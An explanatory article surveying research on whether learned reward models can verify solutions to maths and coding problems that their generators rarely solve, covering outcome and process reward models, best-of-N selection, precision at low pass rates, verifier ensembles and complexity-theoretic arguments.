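# Can reward models verify solutions to problems their generators cannot solve?

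## The question and the terms it needs

A reward model is a neural network that scores another model's responses. Developers of language models use the scores to pick the best of several responses, or as the signal in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that score higher. When the responses are solutions to problems in mathematics, science or programming, the score is in effect a judgment of whether the solution is right. A reward model used this way is called a verifier, and the model that proposes the solutions is called the generator.

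A student who cannot find a proof may still be able to follow one and notice where it goes wrong. If the same holds for trained models, a verifier could pick out the occasional correct solution to a problem that its generator almost always fails, without being shown the answer. It is unclear how far to trust the verifier's judgment on such problems. Even for people, following a proof is not wholly separate from finding one. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training to mark the earliest mistake in solutions to competition problems. The annotators did not have to solve the problems themselves, but they still hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, and their work became slower and less accurate. The researchers eventually gave them reference solutions.

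### What a verifier takes in and what it learns from

Some verifiers are ordinary programs, such as a script that runs code against a set of tests or a formal proof checker, which checks proofs written in a formal language. A learned verifier is a trained model, so its verdict is an estimate that depends on its training examples.

The idea of training a verifier for mathematical solutions goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021). The OpenAI team collected about 8,500 grade-school word problems (the GSM8K dataset), briefly trained a generator on them, and drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem. They labeled a solution correct if it reached the known final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a proposed solution to a problem is correct. At test time,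 the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered in a single attempt.

Such a verifier is now called an outcome reward model (ORM). It gives one score to a whole solution to a problem, and it learns from labels that usually record only whether the final answer was right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared it with a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step given the problem and the solution so far. The PRM's labels came from human annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and everything from it onwards as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels.

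Labels of this kind are expensive, and OpenAI's 2023 process reward model used hundreds of thousands of them. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists two substitutes. One is to compare the steps with a worked reference solution. The other is the rollout, in which a generator completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's label.

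A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. In the version that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative Verifiers*, the model reads the problem and the solution, writes a step-by-step critique, and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written critiques. The researchers trained the model on critiques that another language model wrote with a reference solution in view, keeping only those whose verdict matched the label. "Generative" describes how the model produces its verdict, while "outcome" and "process" describe what it judges, so the categories overlap. The verifier that Khalifa and colleagues built, for example, is a generative PRM. A general-purpose language model prompted to act as judge, without training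 for the task, is also a generative verifier.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the difference. Tim replaces a $60-a-month cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The task is to find how much he saves. The bundle costs 80% of $20, or $16, so he now pays $26 and saves $34. The proposed solution takes 80% of $10 instead, which gives $8 for the bundle, $18 in total, and a saving of $42.

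An ORM, which reads the whole solution and outputs only a score, gave it 0.999, near certainty that it was correct. The generative verifier gave it 0.0015. Its critique calculated that the bundle should cost $16 and marked the step with $8 as wrong. A PRM that had learned its labels well would give a high score to the step with Netflix's price and low scores from the bundle onwards. The contrast is starker than usual because the researchers picked the example to make a point. In a second example, a high-school problem about the equation of a line, the generative verifier again found the faulty step, but its average score for the wrong solution was 0.438, so many of its critiques must have rated the solution as more likely right than wrong.

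None of these verifiers is given the correct answer. Verifiers in some related work are, such as those in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which compare a response with a reference answer to extend automatic marking to subjects where answers vary in form. That is a different task, and its results do not carry over. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues gave eight language models 237 solutions to hard physics questions and asked them to flag any that contained an error. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 80% when the models were given the correct answer, but they improved only at catching solutions with a wrong answer. The researchers found no evidence of a gain on solutions that reached the right answer through a mistake. They then gave seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and told them that those answers were known to be correct. The models'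 flagging rate fell by 66 percentage points, to well below their rate when given no answer.

### Three meanings of "cannot solve"

When researchers say that a generator cannot solve a problem, they usually mean that it very rarely succeeds. They measure this by the pass rate, the share of its sampled attempts that are correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the pass rate from 64 attempts per problem. A generator with a true pass rate of 1% would fail all 64 attempts about 53% of the time, so an estimate of zero does not show that the generator can never solve the problem. A problem can therefore be out of reach in practice even though the generator solves it once every few hundred attempts, which leaves a correct solution for a verifier to identify.

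A stricter sense requires that the model underlying the verifier also fail on the problem. Zhou and colleagues measure this separately by prompting each verifier to solve the problems itself. A verifier that can solve a problem can check a solution by comparing the final answer with its own. The generative verifier in the streaming example did something close to this when it computed the price of the bundle. When a strong verifier helps a weak generator in this way, we learn little about whether a model can check a solution it could not have found, as the student does with the proof.

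In other cases, nobody, human or machine, has solved the problem. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give such open problems as a main reason for wanting models that can check their own proofs. But they tested their system on competition problems that all had known solutions, because to score a verifier, someone has to know which of its verdicts were right. On an open problem, this takes either experts who read the proof or a formal proof checker.

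An experiment in which a verifier picks out a generator's rare successes is evidence only about the generator's limits. It doesn't show how well the verifier would do on problems that its own model is equally unable to solve. It is even weaker evidence about open problems, where proposed solutions may use ideas absent from the verifier's training data.

### Right answers and valid solutions

Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Uesato and colleagues found a language model that also reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

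Correct answers reached through a wrong step are rare at grade-school level but more common on harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH (high-school competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets that reach olympiad level. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier. The best count for current models comes from Yeadon and colleagues' physics set, where GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right answer 154 times and 24 of those solutions, about 16%, contained an error. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error, while Yeadon and colleagues did not if the claim was plausible. The count of 24 is also uncertain, since the lead author had to settle the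 label himself in 16 of the cases.

Proofs often have no final answer to check, and success on final-answer problems is a poor guide to whether a model can write correct proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on two well-known final-answer competitions, AIME and HMMT, but that models frequently "prove" false statements.

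So it matters whether a verifier's labels record a correct final answer or valid reasoning. The usual ORM labels record the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that this marks some flawed solutions as correct, and when Zhou and colleagues report that a verifier accepted a "correct" solution, they also mean only that its final answer matched. Human step labels record validity. Rollout labels are also assigned to steps, but they depend on final answers, because a step gets a good label whenever the generator tends to reach the right answer after it, even if the step is unsound. Shao and colleagues had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 for rigour and completeness, so their labels record the validity of the whole proof, not of each step.

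What a model learns can differ from what its labels record. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They guess that recognising a sound step was simpler for the model than computing the answer internally. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who has only final answers to train on. But the problems were grade-school arithmetic, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers, and Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising. The two kinds of label differ much more often on olympiad problems, where a third to a half of right answers in the 2024 sample came with a wrong step.

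### How to count a verifier's errors

A verifier can fail by rejecting a correct solution or by accepting a wrong one. The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions it rejects. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and 10 are correct, a pass rate of 1%. The invented figures below are for a verifier with both rates at 90%.

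| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong solutions | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The verifier has judged 900 of the 1,000 solutions correctly. Yet of the 108 that it accepted, only 9 are in fact correct. This share is the precision, here about 8%, and it is what somebody who relies on an accepted solution needs to know. If p is the pass rate, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate, then

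precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

On an easy problem with a pass rate of 50%, the same verifier would have a precision of 90%. To reach even 50% precision on the hard problem with the same true positive rate, it would have to reject about 99.1% of wrong solutions.

Accuracy is misleading when few solutions are correct. A verifier that rejected every one of the 1,000 solutions would be 99% accurate but would never identify a correct one. Many researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, which gives that verifier 50%, the same as random guessing. But verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can differ in precision. At a pass rate of 1%, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects 65% of wrong ones has a precision of about 3%, while one that accepts 65% of correct solutions and rejects 95% of wrong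 ones has a precision of about 12%, though both have a balanced accuracy of 80%.

Real verifiers do differ in this lopsided way. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six language models as judges of olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% behind the frontier models in balanced accuracy, which sounds like a modest general deficit. Almost all of it came from one side. On average the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, while their rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by 1.1 points. The wording of the instructions could also shift a judge from one error to the other. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking brought the acceptance of flawed proofs close to zero for most models, and made them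 reject many correct proofs in exchange. (Naik and colleagues, like Yeadon and colleagues, treat the presence of an error as the "positive" case, which swaps the names of the two rates.)

A verifier is reliable on problems that its generator cannot solve only if both rates are high on those problems in particular. An average over a whole benchmark can hide poor performance on them. For example, a verifier that is right 95% of the time on 900 easy problems and 50% of the time on 100 hard ones averages above 90%. The true positive rate is also most difficult to measure on the hard problems, because measuring it requires correct solutions and the generator produces hardly any. Zhou and colleagues tried to test each verifier on four correct and four wrong solutions per problem from each generator, but on the hardest problems they had to use however many correct ones existed.

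## Finding a rare correct solution among many attempts

The most direct way to test a verifier on hard problems is to let a generator attempt each problem many times and see whether the verifier picks out a correct attempt. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 attempts per problem. The method is called best-of-N because the system returns the highest-scoring of N attempts. Its accuracy cannot exceed its coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the N attempts is correct. A perfect verifier would reach that limit. For a real system, the gap between coverage and accuracy is the share of problems for which the generator found a correct solution but the verifier failed to select one.

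### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, in which a generator and a process reward model were built from the same base model, GPT-4. Human labelers read the generator's solutions to competition problems from the MATH set and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first mistake. They had the correct final answer but no worked solution. They produced about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

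Most of the solutions the labelers read had wrong final answers but high PRM scores. In each of ten rounds, the researchers scored new solutions with their latest PRM, sent the labelers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, and retrained the PRM on the resulting labels. This suits best-of-N, which uses only the top-scoring solution, because a wrong solution does harm there only if it outscores the rest. In a small-scale simulation, the method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions picked at random.

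The PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score of the whole solution is the product of these probabilities. For example, twenty-five steps at 0.99 give a score of about 0.78, while a single step at 0.05 makes the score less than 0.05, however high the others are. The product slightly penalises long solutions, but using the lowest step probability instead changed the final result by less than one percentage point.

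Lightman and colleagues had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems kept out of training. The process reward model's (PRM's) top choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. The PRM's lead over both widened as the number of attempts grew.

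The comparison between the two reward models is not quite fair, because the ORM was trained on a different and roughly ten times larger set of solutions. The researchers therefore trained smaller models of both kinds on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them. The models trained on step labels still did better than those trained on whole-solution labels at every amount of data tested.

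The researchers also divided the test problems into fifths by the generator's pass rate. The PRM did better than the ORM in every fifth, and extra attempts helped most on the hardest problems. On the easiest fifth, the ORM's results fell slightly as N grew, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the ORM scores highly. This is a mild case of overoptimisation, in which pushing up a reward model's score stops improving the true result. But each fifth holds about 100 problems, so the average for the hardest fifth does not show how the PRM did on problems that the generator solves once in a thousand attempts. The only evidence on those is a handful of examples that the researchers printed.

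### A solution found once in a thousand attempts

The hardest of these examples is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator's pass rate on it was 0.1%. The solution that the PRM ranked first runs to about 25 short lines, which come down to six moves:

| The expression becomes | Reason |
|---|---|
| (sin 100° + 4 sin 100° cos 100°) / cos 100° | tan θ = sin θ / cos θ, then a common denominator |
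| (sin 100° + 2 sin 200°) / cos 100° | 2 sin θ cos θ = sin 2θ |
| (sin 100° − 2 sin 20°) / cos 100° | sin(180° + θ) = −sin θ |
| (2 sin 20° − cos 10°) / sin 10° | sin 100° = cos 10° and cos 100° = −sin 10° |
| (cos 10° − √3 sin 10° − cos 10°) / sin 10° | 20° = 30° − 10°, so 2 sin 20° = cos 10° − √3 sin 10° |
| −√3 | the cos 10° terms cancel, and then sin 10° |

Each step is easy to check because it uses one identity from a school textbook. A reader who doubts a step can evaluate the expressions before and after it on a calculator. Every line should come to about −1.732, and a wrong step would almost always change that number.

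Finding the steps is much harder, because several identities apply at every line and most of them don't lead to the answer. In the fifth step, the cosines cancel because 20° is written as 30° − 10°. Writing 20° as twice 10° would be at least as natural, but it gives cos 10° (4 sin 10° − 1) / sin 10°, which is equally true and no closer to a plain number. A solver can't tell from the fourth line which form to use, but a checker doesn't have to choose.

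If the researchers computed the pass rate from the same 1,860 attempts, only one or two of them were correct, and the PRM scored one of these above every wrong solution. This is more interesting than a strong verifier helping a weak generator, because here both came from the same base model. After training on step labels, a model that could hardly ever produce this solution could recognise it. Part of that ability came from human labelers, though, who labeled problems from the same collection as the test.

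Memorisation is another possible explanation, since people discuss MATH problems online and GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the solutions. Lightman and colleagues reply that a generator that had memorised a problem would not fail it so often. This is a good argument about the generator but a weaker one about the PRM, since a model might recognise an answer that it cannot generate.

The results on newer questions are more reassuring. On 234 questions from exams released after OpenAI had compiled GPT-4's training data, with 100 attempts per question, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. On the questions from the AMC mathematics competitions, the PRM's choice was right 53.2% of the time, against 32.8% for voting. So the PRM must often have picked a right answer that was not the most common one.

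### One factorisation, solved correctly and incorrectly

Another problem appears twice among the examples, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The task is to factor x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 as far as possible into polynomials with integer coefficients, then add the factors' values at x = 1. The generator solved the problem in 4.5% of its attempts.

Both solutions reach (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ − 1) and correctly factor x⁴ − 1 into (x² + 1)(x + 1)(x − 1). The harder part is x⁴ + 4, which looks as if it can't be factored. The correct solution, which the PRM ranked first, uses Sophie Germain's identity to factor it into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). At x = 1 the five factors are 5, 1, 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 10.

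The wrong solution treats x⁴ + 4 as a difference of two squares and writes (x² + 2)(x² − 2), which is really x⁴ − 4. The PRM caught the mistake at that step. (The solution goes on to multiply the values instead of adding them and arrives at 0, but by then it is already lost.)

A checker can test both versions of the step by multiplying out the brackets, without knowing Sophie Germain's identity. The generator has to know the identity or rediscover it, which probably explains much of the low pass rate.

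However, multiplication doesn't test everything in the problem. Suppose a solution left x⁴ + 4 as it was, claiming it could not be factored. Every multiplication would be correct, and the total would be 9. To reject this solution, a verifier would have to find the missing factors itself or know a general test for whether they exist, so checking a claim that something is impossible can be about as hard as solving the problem.

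### Mistakes that the PRM accepted

Lightman and colleagues also included four wrong solutions to problems that the PRM rated as correct. The generator's pass rates on those problems were between 9.1% and 18.5%, far higher than on the trigonometric one.

In one of them, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each colour. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator reasoned that the two must exchange balls of the same colour, so it counted five favourable outcomes, one per colour, out of 5 × 6 = 30, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she chose, and he can return either. There are therefore 10 favourable outcomes, and the correct answer is 1/3.

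In another, each term of a sequence depends on the previous four, and the task is to add the 531st, 753rd and 975th terms. The generator correctly worked out the first 14 terms. The eleventh is 211, like the first, and the twelfth is 375, like the second, so the sequence repeats every 10 terms. The generator wrote that it repeats every 12 and got 317, when the correct total is 898. The PRM accepted the claim even though the terms that contradict it were a few lines earlier in the same solution.

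Each mistake is in a sentence that sounds right when read alone. A reader must picture what is in the bags to notice the first, and compare the sentence with a list to notice the second. The trigonometric solution contains hardly any such claims, since nearly every line is an equation that can be checked against the one before. It may therefore have been unusually easy to judge step by step.

It is hard to say how favourable the examples are, because the researchers describe the correct solutions they printed as "cherry-picked". They report that the PRM regularly picks out correct solutions to problems with pass rates in the low single-digit percentages, but they give no count, and those rates are at least ten times that of the trigonometric problem. The generator also solved each of these problems occasionally, so none of the examples shows the PRM judging a solution that the generator could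 not produce.

### How low the false positive rate has to be

At a pass rate of 0.1%, a pool of 1,860 attempts holds about 2 correct solutions and 1,858 wrong ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones (its false positive rate). On average, it will accept about 1.7 correct solutions and 19 wrong ones, for a precision of about 8%. This is about the same precision as in the earlier example, where the pass rate was 1% and the false positive rate was 10%. Whenever correct solutions become ten times rarer, the false positive rate must also fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. For an accepted solution to be as likely right as wrong at a pass rate of 0.1%, the verifier could accept only about 0.09% of wrong solutions.

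Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a general formula for a system that makes N independent attempts at a problem and returns one at random from those that the verifier accepts. In the notation of the earlier formula for precision, with FPR for 1 − TNR, the verifier accepts any given attempt with probability

s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

and the system returns a correct solution with probability

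precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. It approaches 1 as the attempts mount up, and the whole expression approaches the precision, which does not depend on N. With a pass rate of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 90%, the formula gives these figures:

| Attempts | Coverage | Correct solution returned, FPR 1% | Correct solution returned, FPR 0.09% |
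|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| 1,860 | 84% | 8% | 48% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 8% | 50% |

At 100 attempts, the two verifiers look similar because both usually accept few solutions or none. The difference becomes clear only in large pools of attempts. A verifier that performs well in a test with few attempts may therefore be inadequate for finding very rare solutions, which requires many.

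Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring solution rather than a random accepted one. Iyengar shows that its limit is the precision among the highest-scoring solutions. This can be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted solutions, depending on whether the verifier's highest scores are also its most reliable. In the trigonometric example, none of about 1,858 wrong solutions scored above the correct one, so the PRM was accurate enough on that problem. But this is only one problem, and the researchers chose to print it because the PRM had succeeded.

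### When further attempts stop helping

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000, a gain of about 20 problems. The researchers then tried to select correct answers using majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. The largest improvement any of them made between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one problem.

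Voting was bound to fail on those 20 problems, because the correct answer appeared less than once in a hundred attempts and so would not be the most common. The reward model could have succeeded, because it scores each solution separately. It was an off-the-shelf model that ranked high for reasoning on RewardBench, a leaderboard of reward models. The PRM from *Let's Verify Step by Step* was trained on hundreds of thousands of labels on solutions to competition problems, and its advantage over voting kept growing past 1,000 attempts. So a learned verifier can keep improving past 100 attempts, but a high ranking on a general leaderboard doesn't guarantee that it will.

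Some solutions reach the right answer by a lucky guess, which leaves a verifier no valid reasoning to recognise. Brown and colleagues read 105 Llama solutions that reached correct answers to grade-school problems, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. For problems with a pass rate of 10% or less, they judged it valid in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the four invalid ones were for a problem whose official answer was wrong.

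That is encouraging, but luck probably plays a larger role on MATH. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of MATH problems on its first attempt, reached a coverage of 57% with 10,000 attempts, and it probably didn't reason its way to all those answers. Some of the gap between 98% and 41% may therefore come from lucky guesses that a good verifier should reject.

The gap disappears where a formal proof checker can verify solutions. On problems written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, every increase in coverage is an increase in problems solved. Ordinary software tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues ran the tests from CodeContests, a dataset of competitive programming problems, on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, the tests rejected at least one of these solutions.

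A system can usually make up for false rejections of this kind with more attempts, but it cannot do so for false acceptances, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed with short Python tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They resampled each model's solutions until one passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked that solution against a much larger set of hidden tests. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote code that also cut off the decimals, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

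Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For many of them, the share of passing solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt, so they could not have matched it even with unlimited attempts. One reason is that most of a weak model's attempts are wrong, which gives the tests more chances to pass a wrong one. But Iyengar found that a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests when it comes from a more capable generator.

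Stroebl and colleagues also found that the solutions a system returns get worse the longer it has to search. They explain this with a simple model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy (87% pass rate) and 42% are hard (13% pass rate). The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

With these figures, a first attempt that passes the tests is correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and a second attempt that passes is correct only 58% of the time. After two failures, a third attempt that passes is correct 42% of the time. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so a solution that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong.

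It can therefore be best to stop after a few attempts, even ignoring the compute they use. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of returning a wrong program at four times the benefit of returning a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they tested this way. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero.

Their verifiers were test suites, not learned models, but the ceiling applies to any verifier that only accepts or rejects and sometimes accepts wrong solutions. A reward model gives finer scores, but it can avoid the ceiling only if wrong solutions rarely get the highest scores.

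### Combining several verifiers

If one verifier accepts too many wrong solutions, requiring several verifiers with different weaknesses to agree might reduce the number accepted. Suppose three verifiers each have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. All three would accept 73% of correct solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones. If 0.1% of attempts are correct, requiring all three to agree would raise precision from under 1% to about 42%.

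Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open reward models and language-model judges in a system named Weaver. The gap is the difference between coverage and the share of problems a system answers correctly. Weaver turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes, discards verifiers that seem uninformative, and gives more weight to the accurate ones.

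To find out which are accurate, it needs very few labeled examples. If the verifiers' errors are independent, how often each pair agrees depends only on the accuracy of the two and on the share of solutions that are correct. The researchers estimated that share from labels on 1% of the problems and could then work back from the rates of agreement to the accuracies. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 solutions to each problem, with these results:

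| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten top reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closes almost four fifths of the gap between majority voting and coverage. An unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models did worse than majority voting, so the gain comes from giving more weight to the more reliable verifiers.

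Correct answers were not rare in this experiment, however. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver has trouble selecting a correct answer on AIMO 2024, a harder mathematics set on which few attempts succeed. They also explored fitting separate weights for problems of different difficulty, but they measured difficulty by the actual ratio of correct to wrong solutions, which would be unknown for an unsolved problem.

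It is also doubtful that judges err independently. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a 500-problem subset of MATH fool at least six out of eight language-model judges. When a wrong solution convinces most judges, a majority vote is more likely to accept it than a single judge is. Suppose that moving from one judge to a panel raises the acceptance rate from 80% to 90% for correct solutions and from 20% to 30% for wrong ones. The rate grows by an eighth for correct solutions but by half for wrong ones, so precision falls. Iyengar proves that a larger panel lowers the precision a system approaches with many attempts exactly when it increases the acceptance rate proportionally more for wrong solutions than for correct ones. Real judges met this condition on the MATH problems but not on GPQA.

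For a similar reason, adding a second generator helps less than one might hope. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but their per-problem pass rates on MATH have a correlation of 0.80, so they mostly fail on the same problems.

### Results from 2026

Two theoretical papers from 2026 disagree somewhat about how much selection can achieve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that without a sound verifier, such as a proof assistant, a system can solve no more than the share of problems on which the generator's most common answer is right. That limit holds for voting, but learned verifiers can exceed it. The correct answer to the trigonometric problem appeared in about one attempt in a thousand, so it was very unlikely to win a vote. Across the 500 test problems, the PRM, which is not sound, beat voting by almost nine percentage points.

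*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that having a correct candidate in a pool is not enough by itself to identify it. Selecting it requires another source of information, such as a test, a proof checker, or a learned reviewer that has information relevant to the task.

Learned selectors seem to get worse at picking out correct solutions as problems get harder. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports an experiment in which a learned selector chose among 16 solutions per problem. The selector closed 29% of the gap between majority voting and coverage on an older set of hard geometry problems, but only 13% on a newer set of 441 hard problems. A larger generator raised coverage by 2.8 percentage points but the selector's accuracy by just 0.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The 29% and 13% are both much lower than Weaver's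 four fifths, but difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the number of verifiers and the kind of problem also differ.

The usual benchmarks contain few problems with a rare correct solution. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) lists the results of 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition. It classes four problems as hard, with at most two correct attempts each, and notes that most selection methods fail on such problems. Three of the four had no correct attempts, so no verifier could have helped. Only the fourth, with one correct attempt out of 32, can test whether a verifier would find a rare correct solution.

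## Why checking can be easier than solving, and when it is not

The trigonometric solution was easy to check because the checker had no choices to make. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, makes this contrast between checking and solving precise. It helps explain where checking should be easier and where the advantage disappears, but we can't use it to determine how accurately a trained model checks solutions.

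### Hamiltonian cycles and P versus NP

On a map of 20 towns, a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town exactly once and uses only existing roads. In mathematical terms, the map is a graph, the towns are its vertices and the roads are its edges. To check a proposed tour, a program confirms that each of the 20 steps follows a road and that no town repeats. To find a tour by brute force, it may have to check 19!/2 candidates, about 6 × 10^16, because the starting town doesn't matter, the other 19 can come in any order, and a tour and its reverse count as one. At a billion tours a second, trying them all would take almost two years.

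Better algorithms reuse partial results and can handle 20 vertices in seconds. But in the worst case, every known algorithm still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of vertices, while the time to check a tour grows far more slowly.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a tour is a certificate that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists expect that NP contains other problems too, but nobody has proved it. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other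 problem in NP.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would settle little about reward models. It would mean that no algorithm quickly solves the problem on every graph, but most graphs could still be easy. The proof would also concern checkers that make no look-up errors, whereas a learned verifier may misread the list of edges, and complexity theory does not predict how often that happens.

### A language model that checks tours it cannot find

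Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether a model has to learn to solve problems in order to check solutions. They compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has a small extra layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a problem and a response into a score. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score for a response y to a problem x is

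r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model writes y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. A response scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to check solutions without learning to solve the problems. This rules out one suggested reason why implicit reward models often rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. The suggestion was that an implicit model can't raise a correct solution's score without also becoming more likely to write it, so it would have to learn the harder skill of solving in order to check.

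They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if, on every problem in a task, it scores every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 establishes that an implicit reward model can meet this standard even if, for every problem,

π(correct|x) ≤ π_ref(correct|x) × exp(δ/β).

In other words, training need not multiply the chance of writing a correct response by more than exp(δ/β). Take β = 0.01, the value in their experiments, and a margin of 0.05. The factor is then e^5, or about 148. If the original model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the trained one could rank every correct solution above every wrong one and still solve the problem only about once in 7 million attempts. (With a margin of 1 the factor would be e^100, which is no limit at all, but ranking only requires the margin to be positive.)

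To prove this, we multiply the original model's probabilities for correct responses by exp(δ/β) and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each correct response then scores exactly δ more than each wrong one.

Corollary 1 extends this to problems of growing size. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of success falls no faster than polynomially as problems get longer. A manageable number of attempts will then usually find a solution. If the original model isn't an efficient generator, the verifier built from it need not be one either, because multiplying the chance of success by a constant doesn't change how fast it falls.

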